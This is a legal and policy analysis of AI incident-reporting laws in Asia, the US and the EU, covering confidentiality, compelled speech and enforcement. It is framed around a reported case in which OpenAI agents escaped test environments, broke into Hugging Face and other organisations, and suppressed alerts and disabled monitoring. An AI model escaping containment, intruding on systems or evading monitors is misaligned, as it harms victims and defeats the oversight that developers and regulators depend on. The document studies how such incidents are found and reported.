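| Main law | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Rules on algorithms (2022), generative AI (2023) and cyber incidents (2025) |
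| What the government can obtain | Cooperation with its inquiries | Results of safety measures for very large models, and documents and site inspections when it suspects a breach | Filings and security assessments before launch, explanations of training data, and incident reports within hours |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | An order to correct the breach, then a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Warnings, correction orders, fines under other laws, and suspension of the service |

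**Japan.** Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance, advice and information based on its findings. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI in their products and services to cooperate with government measures. A developer that refused to answer questions about an agent's break-in would therefore breach the Act, but the Act specifies no consequence for doing so. The government could perhaps publish the company's name under its power to take other necessary measures.

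Japan's Parliament deliberately kept the Act's requirements light because it mainly wanted to encourage AI research and adoption. The Act may be more effective than it appears, because Japanese companies have long followed non-binding official guidance. Foreign developers, who make many of the models Japanese companies use, have less reason to follow it. Japan can still punish particular harms under its criminal, copyright and data protection laws.

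South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the American state laws. Its main safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These submissions cover the company's safety work, and the Act sets no deadline for notifying the ministry of a particular incident, so an AI system's escape from a test environment might appear only in later paperwork.

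The ministry has stronger powers once it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. It can require documents and send officials to inspect records at a company's premises, and it can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The fine applies to a company that disobeys such an order, so an uncooperative developer gets several warnings before it risks being fined. Even then, the maximum fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

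Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea, who submits the safety results on their behalf. This gives the ministry someone in the country to deal with, but no easier access to servers in the United States. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to open investigations during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. Companies that neglect these legally binding duties therefore face almost no risk until January 2027 at the earliest.

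**China.** China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies whose services could influence public opinion to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The details include the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of its safety. The 2023 measures on generative AI extended this filing requirement to chatbots and similar services and added a security assessment. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

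The assessment reflects the state's priorities. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that threatens the political order, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and unreliable answers. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that their model answers or refuses them acceptably. From the results, an official can learn a good deal about what the model will write, but much less about whether an agent would try to escape a test.

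Officials can also inspect a service already in operation. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires the provider to explain the source, amount and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works, and to give inspectors technical support. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct a problem, the regulator can suspend the service. For a company that depends on its chatbot for revenue, suspension is a far greater threat than South Korea's fine.

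These measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would give the regulator no authority over an unreleased model. The European Commission is trying to close the same gap through legal interpretation, but the Chinese authorities have informal influence over domestic companies that the Commission lacks.

The rules on cyber incidents apply more widely. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. A leak of personal data on more than a million people counts as relatively serious, as do direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The operator can send the basic facts first but must submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. If it took reasonable precautions and reported as required,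 the authorities may reduce or waive its punishment. The rules work best when the reporting company is the victim. If one company's agent broke into another's servers, the second company would clearly have to report, but it is less clear whether the agent's developer would.

### Bills for a US federal duty

Congress has created one federal duty to report incidents, but implementation has been slow. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a proposed rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. Industry had objected to the scope, the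 cost and the overlap with other duties, and the same issues would come up with AI reporting. Like China's rules, the law mainly concerns organisations that suffer an attack.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill for AI developers, the AEGIS Act, and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a framework the company published in June. Under that framework, the rules would apply to a developer of very large models if it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which the revenue tests in the state laws would miss.

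Covered developers would have to notify the Department of Commerce of major safety incidents, test their models, protect whistleblowers, and publish their safety plans and a report on each new model. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. This would give the department a second source of information, which it lacks under the state laws. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as this did not compromise the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That condition would be hard to enforce if a few evaluators came to depend on the same few developers.

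The government could block a model only to avert a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. In Baker Botts' account, the duties to test, publish and report have no such threshold of harm, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* likewise quotes the company as describing routine testing and independent review. Tom's Hardware's headline, however, suggests that the whole bill takes effect only at this level of harm.

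How much the department would learn depends on how "major safety incident" is defined. Baker Botts notes that the draft borrows language from California's AI laws. If it also borrowed California's definition of a critical safety incident, a breach like the one at Hugging Face might again fall below the reporting threshold, this time nationwide. The definition in the October federal practices would be a better starting point if Congress also decided which of the minor events it covers warrant immediate notice.

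Rival bills address different concerns. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reporting with risk management, independent audits and continuing assessments, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene when a model took a risky action its developer had not intended, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office. Senator Mark Warner wants companies to submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release, which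 would be roughly a compulsory version of what the UK institute does by consent.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, worries that such powers could leave governments less informed. He told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His concern applies most directly to the Kill Switch Act, since the department would probably learn of a loss of control from the developer whose system could be switched off. Anthropic's draft would give companies less to fear, because a report could not lead to a ban without a judge's agreement. But the government could do little about an alarming incident that was unlikely to kill 50 people, and no AI company has yet disclosed an incident on that scale.

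Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts does not list them, but the California, New York and Illinois laws are the obvious candidates. States could no longer decide whether a federal standard is strict enough to replace their own. Incident notices would go to the Commerce Department, and state officials would see them only if the federal law or the department allowed it.

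If Congress displaced the state duties for every developer and imposed federal ones only on the largest, some companies might have no duty to report, because the June framework has size tests that the state rules on incident reports lack. Under the framework, a start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations with $40 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would fall outside the federal rules. It would not have to report an incident that it must now report to California.

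## Legal limits and the protection of what is disclosed

A company can object to a demand for safety information even when a statute authorises the demand. In the United States it can rely on the Constitution or on procedural statutes, and in the EU on principles that bind the Commission in its investigations. Most of these objections would probably fail against a requirement to send an agency a short factual report in confidence. They are stronger against a duty to publish information or to give an opinion about future risks.

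### Searches and overbroad demands

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and US courts apply it to compulsory demands for documents. The *Morton Salt* test requires a demand to be within the agency's authority, definite and relevant. California's demand for a short incident report would easily pass. A company would have a better case against a demand for every document about safety since 2022, though a court would be more likely to narrow that demand than to cancel it.

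Inspections are harder to justify. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that officials generally need a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business if the owner refuses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because an owner who refused could face arrest before any neutral decision-maker reviewed the demand. If BIS used section 705 to inspect a data centre or copy its logs, it would have to allow a similar review.

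Closely regulated industries have less protection, but in *Patel* the Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development is unlikely to qualify while developers need no licence to operate.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a challenge often depends on which of three tests the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. The *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case, applies to commercial speech and requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

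The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for the government to pass. In that 1985 case, the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's requirement that a lawyer who advertised no fees for losing clients also say that those clients might still owe costs. Under the test, the government can require businesses to state uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

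Courts have since become less willing to use the lenient test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California law that made pregnancy centres give visitors certain information, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The judges suggested California could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

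In March 2026, in the first ruling on an AI disclosure law, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints much of the decision. Bernal found that the law probably regulated commercial speech because the summaries help customers compare models. He applied *Central Hudson* and said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026).

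AB 2013 covers data, but safety laws also require companies to disclose information about risk. The better guide to those laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit's November 9 ruling on California's climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court allowed the state to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One was to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court thought too remote from the company's own business. The other, in SB 261, was to report on financial risks from climate change, and the court considered such reporting predictive, subjective and potentially ideological.

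California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and to publish risk assessments. A company that reports that an agent disabled its monitoring is stating a fact about its own operations. An assessment of whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths is a prediction, and the state chose the threshold. The duty to publish assessments is therefore more open to legal challenge than the duty to report incidents. California could answer that the law lets each company choose its own methods and describe what it already does, much as the judges in *X Corp.* had suggested. The comparison with suppliers' emissions might also matter if a state asked developers to report what their customers had done with a model.

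### Whether confidentiality answers the speech objection

Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to legislators mostly concerns public disclosure, but companies can also raise First Amendment objections to confidential reports. This is true even though a report that only an agency reads seems much less like forced speech than a statement on a company's website. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and give the assessments to the state on request. Although California pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, the court held that the First Amendment applied to the duty to write them and blocked that part of the law.

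States have more support from the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report their prices and costs to a state agency. According to Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary on the ruling, reporting requirements in the Ninth Circuit now face strict scrutiny only if they demand a political or ideological statement. The drug makers' association, PhRMA (2026), complained in its petition to the Supreme Court that the judges had accepted Oregon's wish to correct "information asymmetries" as a sufficient reason for the law. That is the losing side's summary, but if it is accurate, the ruling helps AI reporting laws considerably, because the main argument for them is that companies know more than governments do.

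The requirement to report incidents to Cal OES would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The main uncertainty is whether a report about an unreleased model counts as commercial speech. In the climate case, the court treated disclosures of companies' own emissions as commercial speech because they were relevant to investment and other transactions. Judge Bennett dissented, arguing that information does not become commercial just because investors might find it useful. If his view prevailed, the state would have a harder time defending the requirement for unreleased models under the more lenient tests for commercial speech. It would then have to argue that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest and that a confidential notice is a narrow way to pursue it, which seems a respectable argument.

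The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are more vulnerable because they contain the kind of prediction that troubled the court in SB 261. However, the duty covers only assessments the company has already made, whereas in *NetChoice* the state had forced companies to form an opinion.

A company could also argue that a reporting law is too vague to obey. Bernal rejected this argument against AB 2013 because the phrase "high-level summary" was followed by a list of twelve topics. The deception category in the state incident laws has no comparable list. If a state fined a developer for failing to report a case like the Hugging Face breach, the developer could plausibly say that it had no fair warning, especially since Cal OES thought that breach fell below the threshold.

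### Agency overreach and paperwork

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers objected to a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who collected data on their boats. The Supreme Court's decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret such statutes themselves.

*Loper Bright* weakens the legal position of any agency that stretches an old law to cover AI. If the FTC tried to use section 6(b) to create a standing duty to report AI incidents, a court would give its legal interpretation no special weight. A court would also decide independently whether BIS's AI safety questions serve national defence. But section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers "necessary or appropriate" information, and *Loper Bright* gives "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves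 an agency some flexibility. A court could decide for itself what the Act covers and still leave BIS considerable freedom to choose questions within those limits.

*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret state laws. New York's office also has express power to require additional information by regulation, so a developer would have to argue that a particular regulation went beyond that power.

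The Paperwork Reduction Act gives companies a more technical defence. If a federal questionnaire lacks the control number it needs, a company can raise the omission at any point, including in court, to avoid a penalty. But the Act does not cover investigations of particular companies, so it would not help Anthropic or OpenAI resist the FTC's civil investigative demands. It also does not apply to state agencies. Federal courts have not let taxpayers use it to avoid filing returns that a statute itself requires, and they would probably treat an AI reporting duty that Congress wrote directly into law the same way. An agency can also get approval and ask again, so the defence can delay disclosure but not permanently prevent it.

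### Self-incrimination and legal privilege

The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee. An AI company therefore cannot use the risk of prosecution as grounds for withholding an incident report.

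Individuals keep the right to silence when officials want their own testimony. An Anthropic executive questioned by the FTC could refuse an answer that might expose the executive to criminal charges. That risk is realistic if someone has already given a regulator a false account, as Cruise did. Section 705 once gave immunity to people compelled to testify, but Congress removed that provision in 1970, as the U.S. Code records. Immunity now falls under a general federal statute, which lets the government compel the testimony but bars it from using that testimony, or evidence derived from it, to prosecute the witness except for lying.

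Legal privilege is likely to cause more trouble in practice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court protected the answers because the managers had given them to help the company get legal advice. It did not protect the underlying facts, which the authorities could still ask the managers about.

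After an AI agent escapes, a developer may ask its lawyers to run the investigation. Their interview notes would probably be privileged. The logs would not be, because the company would have kept them anyway, and neither would facts such as the date of the escape and the model involved. A technical report may or may not be privileged. In a 2020 case about a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a security firm's report even though lawyers had commissioned it. The court reasoned that Capital One would have needed a similar report for business reasons. A developer whose safety framework commits it to reviewing every incident would have the same difficulty claiming privilege.

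The Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government cannot claim attorney-client privilege over them against other parties. A developer that wants to help officials may therefore send them a new factual account and withhold its lawyers' analysis, so officials would learn what happened but not how the company judged its own mistakes.

### Limits on the European Commission

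EU law requires the Commission to ask only for what its task needs. In addition to the limits in Article 91, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, access to a model must also be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A demand for a model's weights would be hard to justify if evaluators could run every test they needed through a normal connection to the model.

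The best precedent for a company resisting a request is *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission had sent cement makers a very long questionnaire covering many kinds of information, with only a vague explanation of the suspected infringement. The Court of Justice annulled the demand because the companies could not tell why the Commission needed the answers. But EU courts have also upheld very large demands, as in 2023, when the General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to a competition request that required it to search its documents for thousands of combinations of terms. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to argue that the Commission's November questions were unexplained, since the questions concerned incidents that were already public.

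Under EU law, companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case about plastics makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and existing documents, even if these later proved an infringement. It could not force the company to admit the infringement, which the Commission itself had to prove.

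The Court would probably apply the same principle to requests backed by fines under the AI Act, although the Act is not competition law. The Commission could ask how many agents had reached the internet, when staff noticed, and which safeguards were switched off. It could not require the company to say whether it had failed in its duty to contain a systemic risk. Questions about purpose need more care, because in *Orkem* the Court objected to some that would have made the company acknowledge the aim of an unlawful agreement. The Commission could probably ask for the technical reason the safeguards were switched off, but not why the company accepted an unlawful level of risk.

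Incident reports raise the same issue to a lesser degree. A company that describes a harm and the model's part in it is stating facts, and under the Commission's template it does not admit wrongdoing. It would have more reason to object if it had to classify its own conduct as a breach.

Legal advice has less protection in EU investigations than in US ones. Under the Court's competition rulings, privilege covers communications with a lawyer only if they concern the company's defence and the lawyer is independent, not in-house, and can practise in the European Economic Area. If the Court applied these rules to the AI Act, an email from OpenAI's in-house counsel in San Francisco could be privileged in an FTC investigation but not in a Commission one.

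### What protects information after disclosure

Each reporting regime restricts what officials can do with the information they collect.

| Regime | What the law protects | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Anything the President considers confidential, or for which the company requests confidential treatment | Anyone, if the President decides that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence |
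| FTC demands | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony that the agency obtains by compulsion | Congress, and law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports, all exempt from the state's public-records law | For incident and whistleblower reports: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
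| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information | The Commission and member states, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

Under Section 705, an official who wilfully discloses protected answers faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum as for a company employee who wilfully refuses to answer. The clause restricts disclosure but not how the government uses the answers. BIS would therefore have needed a new rule to grant OpenAI's 2024 request that it use them for only one purpose.

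The FTC's confidentiality protection covers more than trade secrets. U.S. Code's *Confidentiality*, the section that covers the agency's evidence, defines material to include transcripts of oral testimony. An executive's account of a safety failure can therefore stay out of public view even if it contains no commercial secret, at least until the agency uses it in a case.

Public-records laws are the other main way reports could reach outsiders. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information and anything that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The general records laws of New York and Illinois exempt trade secrets and commercially damaging information, but a company may have to show that the exemption covers a particular document. California expressly exempts the reports, so developers do not have to show this.

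In the EU, the Commission can require a company under investigation to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company normally has a week to object before disclosure.

Other developers' lawyers may also see a company's documents. A developer facing a fine can ask for access to the Commission's file, which might include a rival's answers. The Commission gives full access only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not share the contents with their client. These advisers must also report it if they go to work for the client or a competitor within three years. A developer might still worry that an outside engineer would remember how its containment system worked.

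### Trade secrets as property

The Constitution also requires the US government to pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in the safety data that pesticide makers submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court based its decision on what a company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified in advance what the agency could disclose, and a company that still applied to register its pesticide had accepted those terms.

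On this reasoning, California would have trouble publishing trade secrets from the summaries that developers sent in 2026, because the state had promised confidentiality in SB 53. It could change the law for future summaries. Developers might answer that Monsanto received a valuable registration in return for its data, while they receive nothing comparable under SB 53.

*Stolfi* makes takings claims against disclosure laws harder to win in the Ninth Circuit. Oregon's law let the state publish drug makers' trade secrets if the public interest required it, although the state had never done so. The judges held that this was not a taking. PhRMA says the ruling left drug makers with no reasonable expectation of secrecy. Other courts may be more sympathetic. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public.

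A company must also show that it has a secret to protect. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries under AB 2013, apparently without difficulty. A developer objecting to a safety report would have to identify the red-teaming method or security design that a rival could copy. An embarrassing test result would rarely qualify as a trade secret.

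### Reports that cannot travel

Confidentiality rules can keep a report from the officials best able to use it. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Suppose a developer reports in its March summary that an unreleased model has begun to hide its mistakes from monitors, but the behavior does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES would have a warning about a national problem and no clear authority to send it to the federal experts who test such models.

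Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing, because internal-use assessments are probably the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They add that sharing a report costs companies little once they have written it. The strongest reason against wider sharing is that the report could leak from each additional recipient.

Federal agencies' rules are also inconsistent, and BIS may have more freedom than the FTC to share companies' answers with a technical body. Section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential answers, but it does not specify whether passing them to another agency counts as disclosure. A provision on old price-control records, which Congress repealed in 1992, expressly barred disclosure "to another Federal agency". The surviving clause does not include those words, so BIS could argue that it may send a red-team result to the centre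 for advanced AI at NIST. Companies would want this question settled before they answered.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the AI Office could be unable to send Australia an incident report that mentioned a break-in at an Australian agency. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its allies to set up such arrangements, including with the UK's AI Security Institute.

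Developers can avoid many of these obstacles by sending the same report to several governments themselves, because the confidentiality rules bind officials and do not generally stop a developer from disclosing its own information. But a developer that wants to resolve a matter quietly has no reason to do this, and one that gets different legal advice in each country may give each government a different account.

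### Leaks and public scrutiny

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. A useful incident report explains how an agent got out and which safeguards failed, and an attacker could use the same details. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they had copied the data, but the case shows that a government archive of companies' security weaknesses is an attractive target. The AI agents that reached government websites in 2026 are another reason to worry.

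Researchers object that reports only officials can read do little to make anyone else safer. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors. These analysts worked from what the companies had published. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to Cal OES, other developers might not have known to check their own test environments.

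Supporters of public disclosure made a similar case in the AB 2013 appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that companies should not decide what the public learns about their systems. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit publisher, described how hard reporting is without disclosure laws. After the Supreme Court struck down California's pregnancy-centre law, one of the Center's journalists spent more than a year tracing contracts and tax filings to find out how clinics in Florida operated, according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. An outsider investigating an unreleased AI model would have even less to work with, because confidential tests don't produce tax filings.

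Officials could disclose that an agent had escaped and what general kind of flaw it used, but keep the code and the security design confidential. They could release more once developers had fixed the flaw. Arnold and Llerena would let governments warn vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate, and they recognise that some details are dangerous to release.

California takes a cautious approach to sharing these reports, requiring Cal OES to anonymise and combine them in an annual summary. Anonymising them will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If only two or three file reports in a year, a description detailed enough to help other engineers may also reveal which company it came from.

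## What compliance and enforcement depend on

Before confidentiality rules matter, a company has to find out that something went wrong, accept that the law covers it, and send a report. If it doesn't report, someone else has to notice, and the regulator needs staff who can follow up and a penalty large enough to matter to the company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of how these steps can fail, though no court has yet tested its allegations.

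### Finding out what the agents did

OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI also ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

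Press reports offer a partial explanation. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter to OpenAI that 14 other attorneys general signed, quotes reports that monitoring systems turned out to be disconnected in some earlier tests. The reports also say that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, so fast that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but OpenAI reported a similar problem in early October, when it said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

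Searching for incidents after they happen is expensive. According to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026), OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, month by month, using some 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and the review could still take months. OpenAI also told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, this is the company's own count, not a list of 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

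A reporting deadline does not make a company look for incidents. A developer that spends $500,000 a day looking for them will find more to report than a rival that spends nothing, and will have to answer more questions. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California in August would narrow that difference.

### Deciding that it counts

Hospitals often fail to report events that are much easier to recognise than an AI agent's misconduct. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Physicians identified the harm from medical records, and investigators found that the hospitals' own incident systems had captured only 14% of the events. The most common reason for a missing report, accounting for 61% of all events, was that staff did not recognise the event as reportable. In the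 other 25%, staff normally reported such events but had not done so this time. The study covered internal reporting, not reports to a regulator.

An AI developer's staff have a harder judgment to make about which incidents to report. California officials thought the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, so quite possibly none of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control was a critical safety incident under SB 53. OpenAI has had its own framework for disclosing such events since September 16. In it, the company promises to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. That standard is broader than the law's, but it is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

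Slides on incident reporting published by NIST recommend defining an incident precisely. They warn against rules that trigger reports inadvertently and deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A precise definition need not be as narrow as California's.

### Noticing that no report has come

When a company fails to report an event as required, the regulator depends on other people to notice it. Reuters found that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

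Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible. Other victims may not detect an intrusion, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways for victims to trace agents found in their systems to a developer. If a victim can name the developer, the regulator can ask the developer why it has not reported the incident.

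**Employees.** SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection applies if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Other staff and outside contractors rely on more general laws. The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025.

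Investigators can also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Among other things, it demands the names of staff who raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those people would be the best witnesses to what the company knew. But engineers may stop raising concerns internally if they see that doing so can put their names in a state's case file. Three weeks earlier, Alabama had joined Iowa's letter, which demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

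**Auditors.** Illinois will require annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have. An annual audit is too slow to replace incident reports. If an auditor reviewed 2027 and reported in March 2028, officials would not learn of a May 2027 escape until ten months after it happened. Auditors could do more good by checking the reporting process. They could sample alerts and check whether each one led to a report or a written reason for not reporting.

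The auditor's independence matters too, because the developer pays the auditor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that regulator-approved auditors could help detect misreporting. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would make it easier to complain about a bad auditor, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

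Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research produced the most detailed account of the Hugging Face breach, but they worked on OpenAI's terms. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission cannot look for incidents the company has not mentioned.

### Under-reporting where the duties are old

Researchers can measure under-reporting only when they have a second record of events to compare with the reports. They have done this, to some extent, for medical devices and cyberattacks.

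US manufacturers of medical devices have had to report deaths and serious injuries since 1984. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied device problems in hospitals and found that fewer than 1% were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no duty to report at the time, and manufacturers could not report problems that hospitals had not told them about. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. An AI company that rents its model to other businesses similarly depends on those customers to tell it about problems.

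A more recent study by Everhart and colleagues (2025) in the *BMJ* examined the timing of 4.4 million first reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers met the usual 30-day deadline for 71% of reports. Another 4.5% arrived within six months, 9.1% arrived later than that, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. The study could not count reports that manufacturers never sent, so it covers only the less serious part of the problem.

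Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that listed companies disclosed with ones they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month an attack was discovered if the company had disclosed it, and by about 3.6% if it had not. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. The gap therefore reflects the severity of the withheld attacks as well as the market's reaction to concealment.

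In one case, the FBI spent seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could count its victims whether or not they had reported the attack. The FBI's director said in January 2023 that only about 20% of them had contacted law enforcement. Victims generally had no duty to tell the FBI, so this figure measures voluntary reporting.

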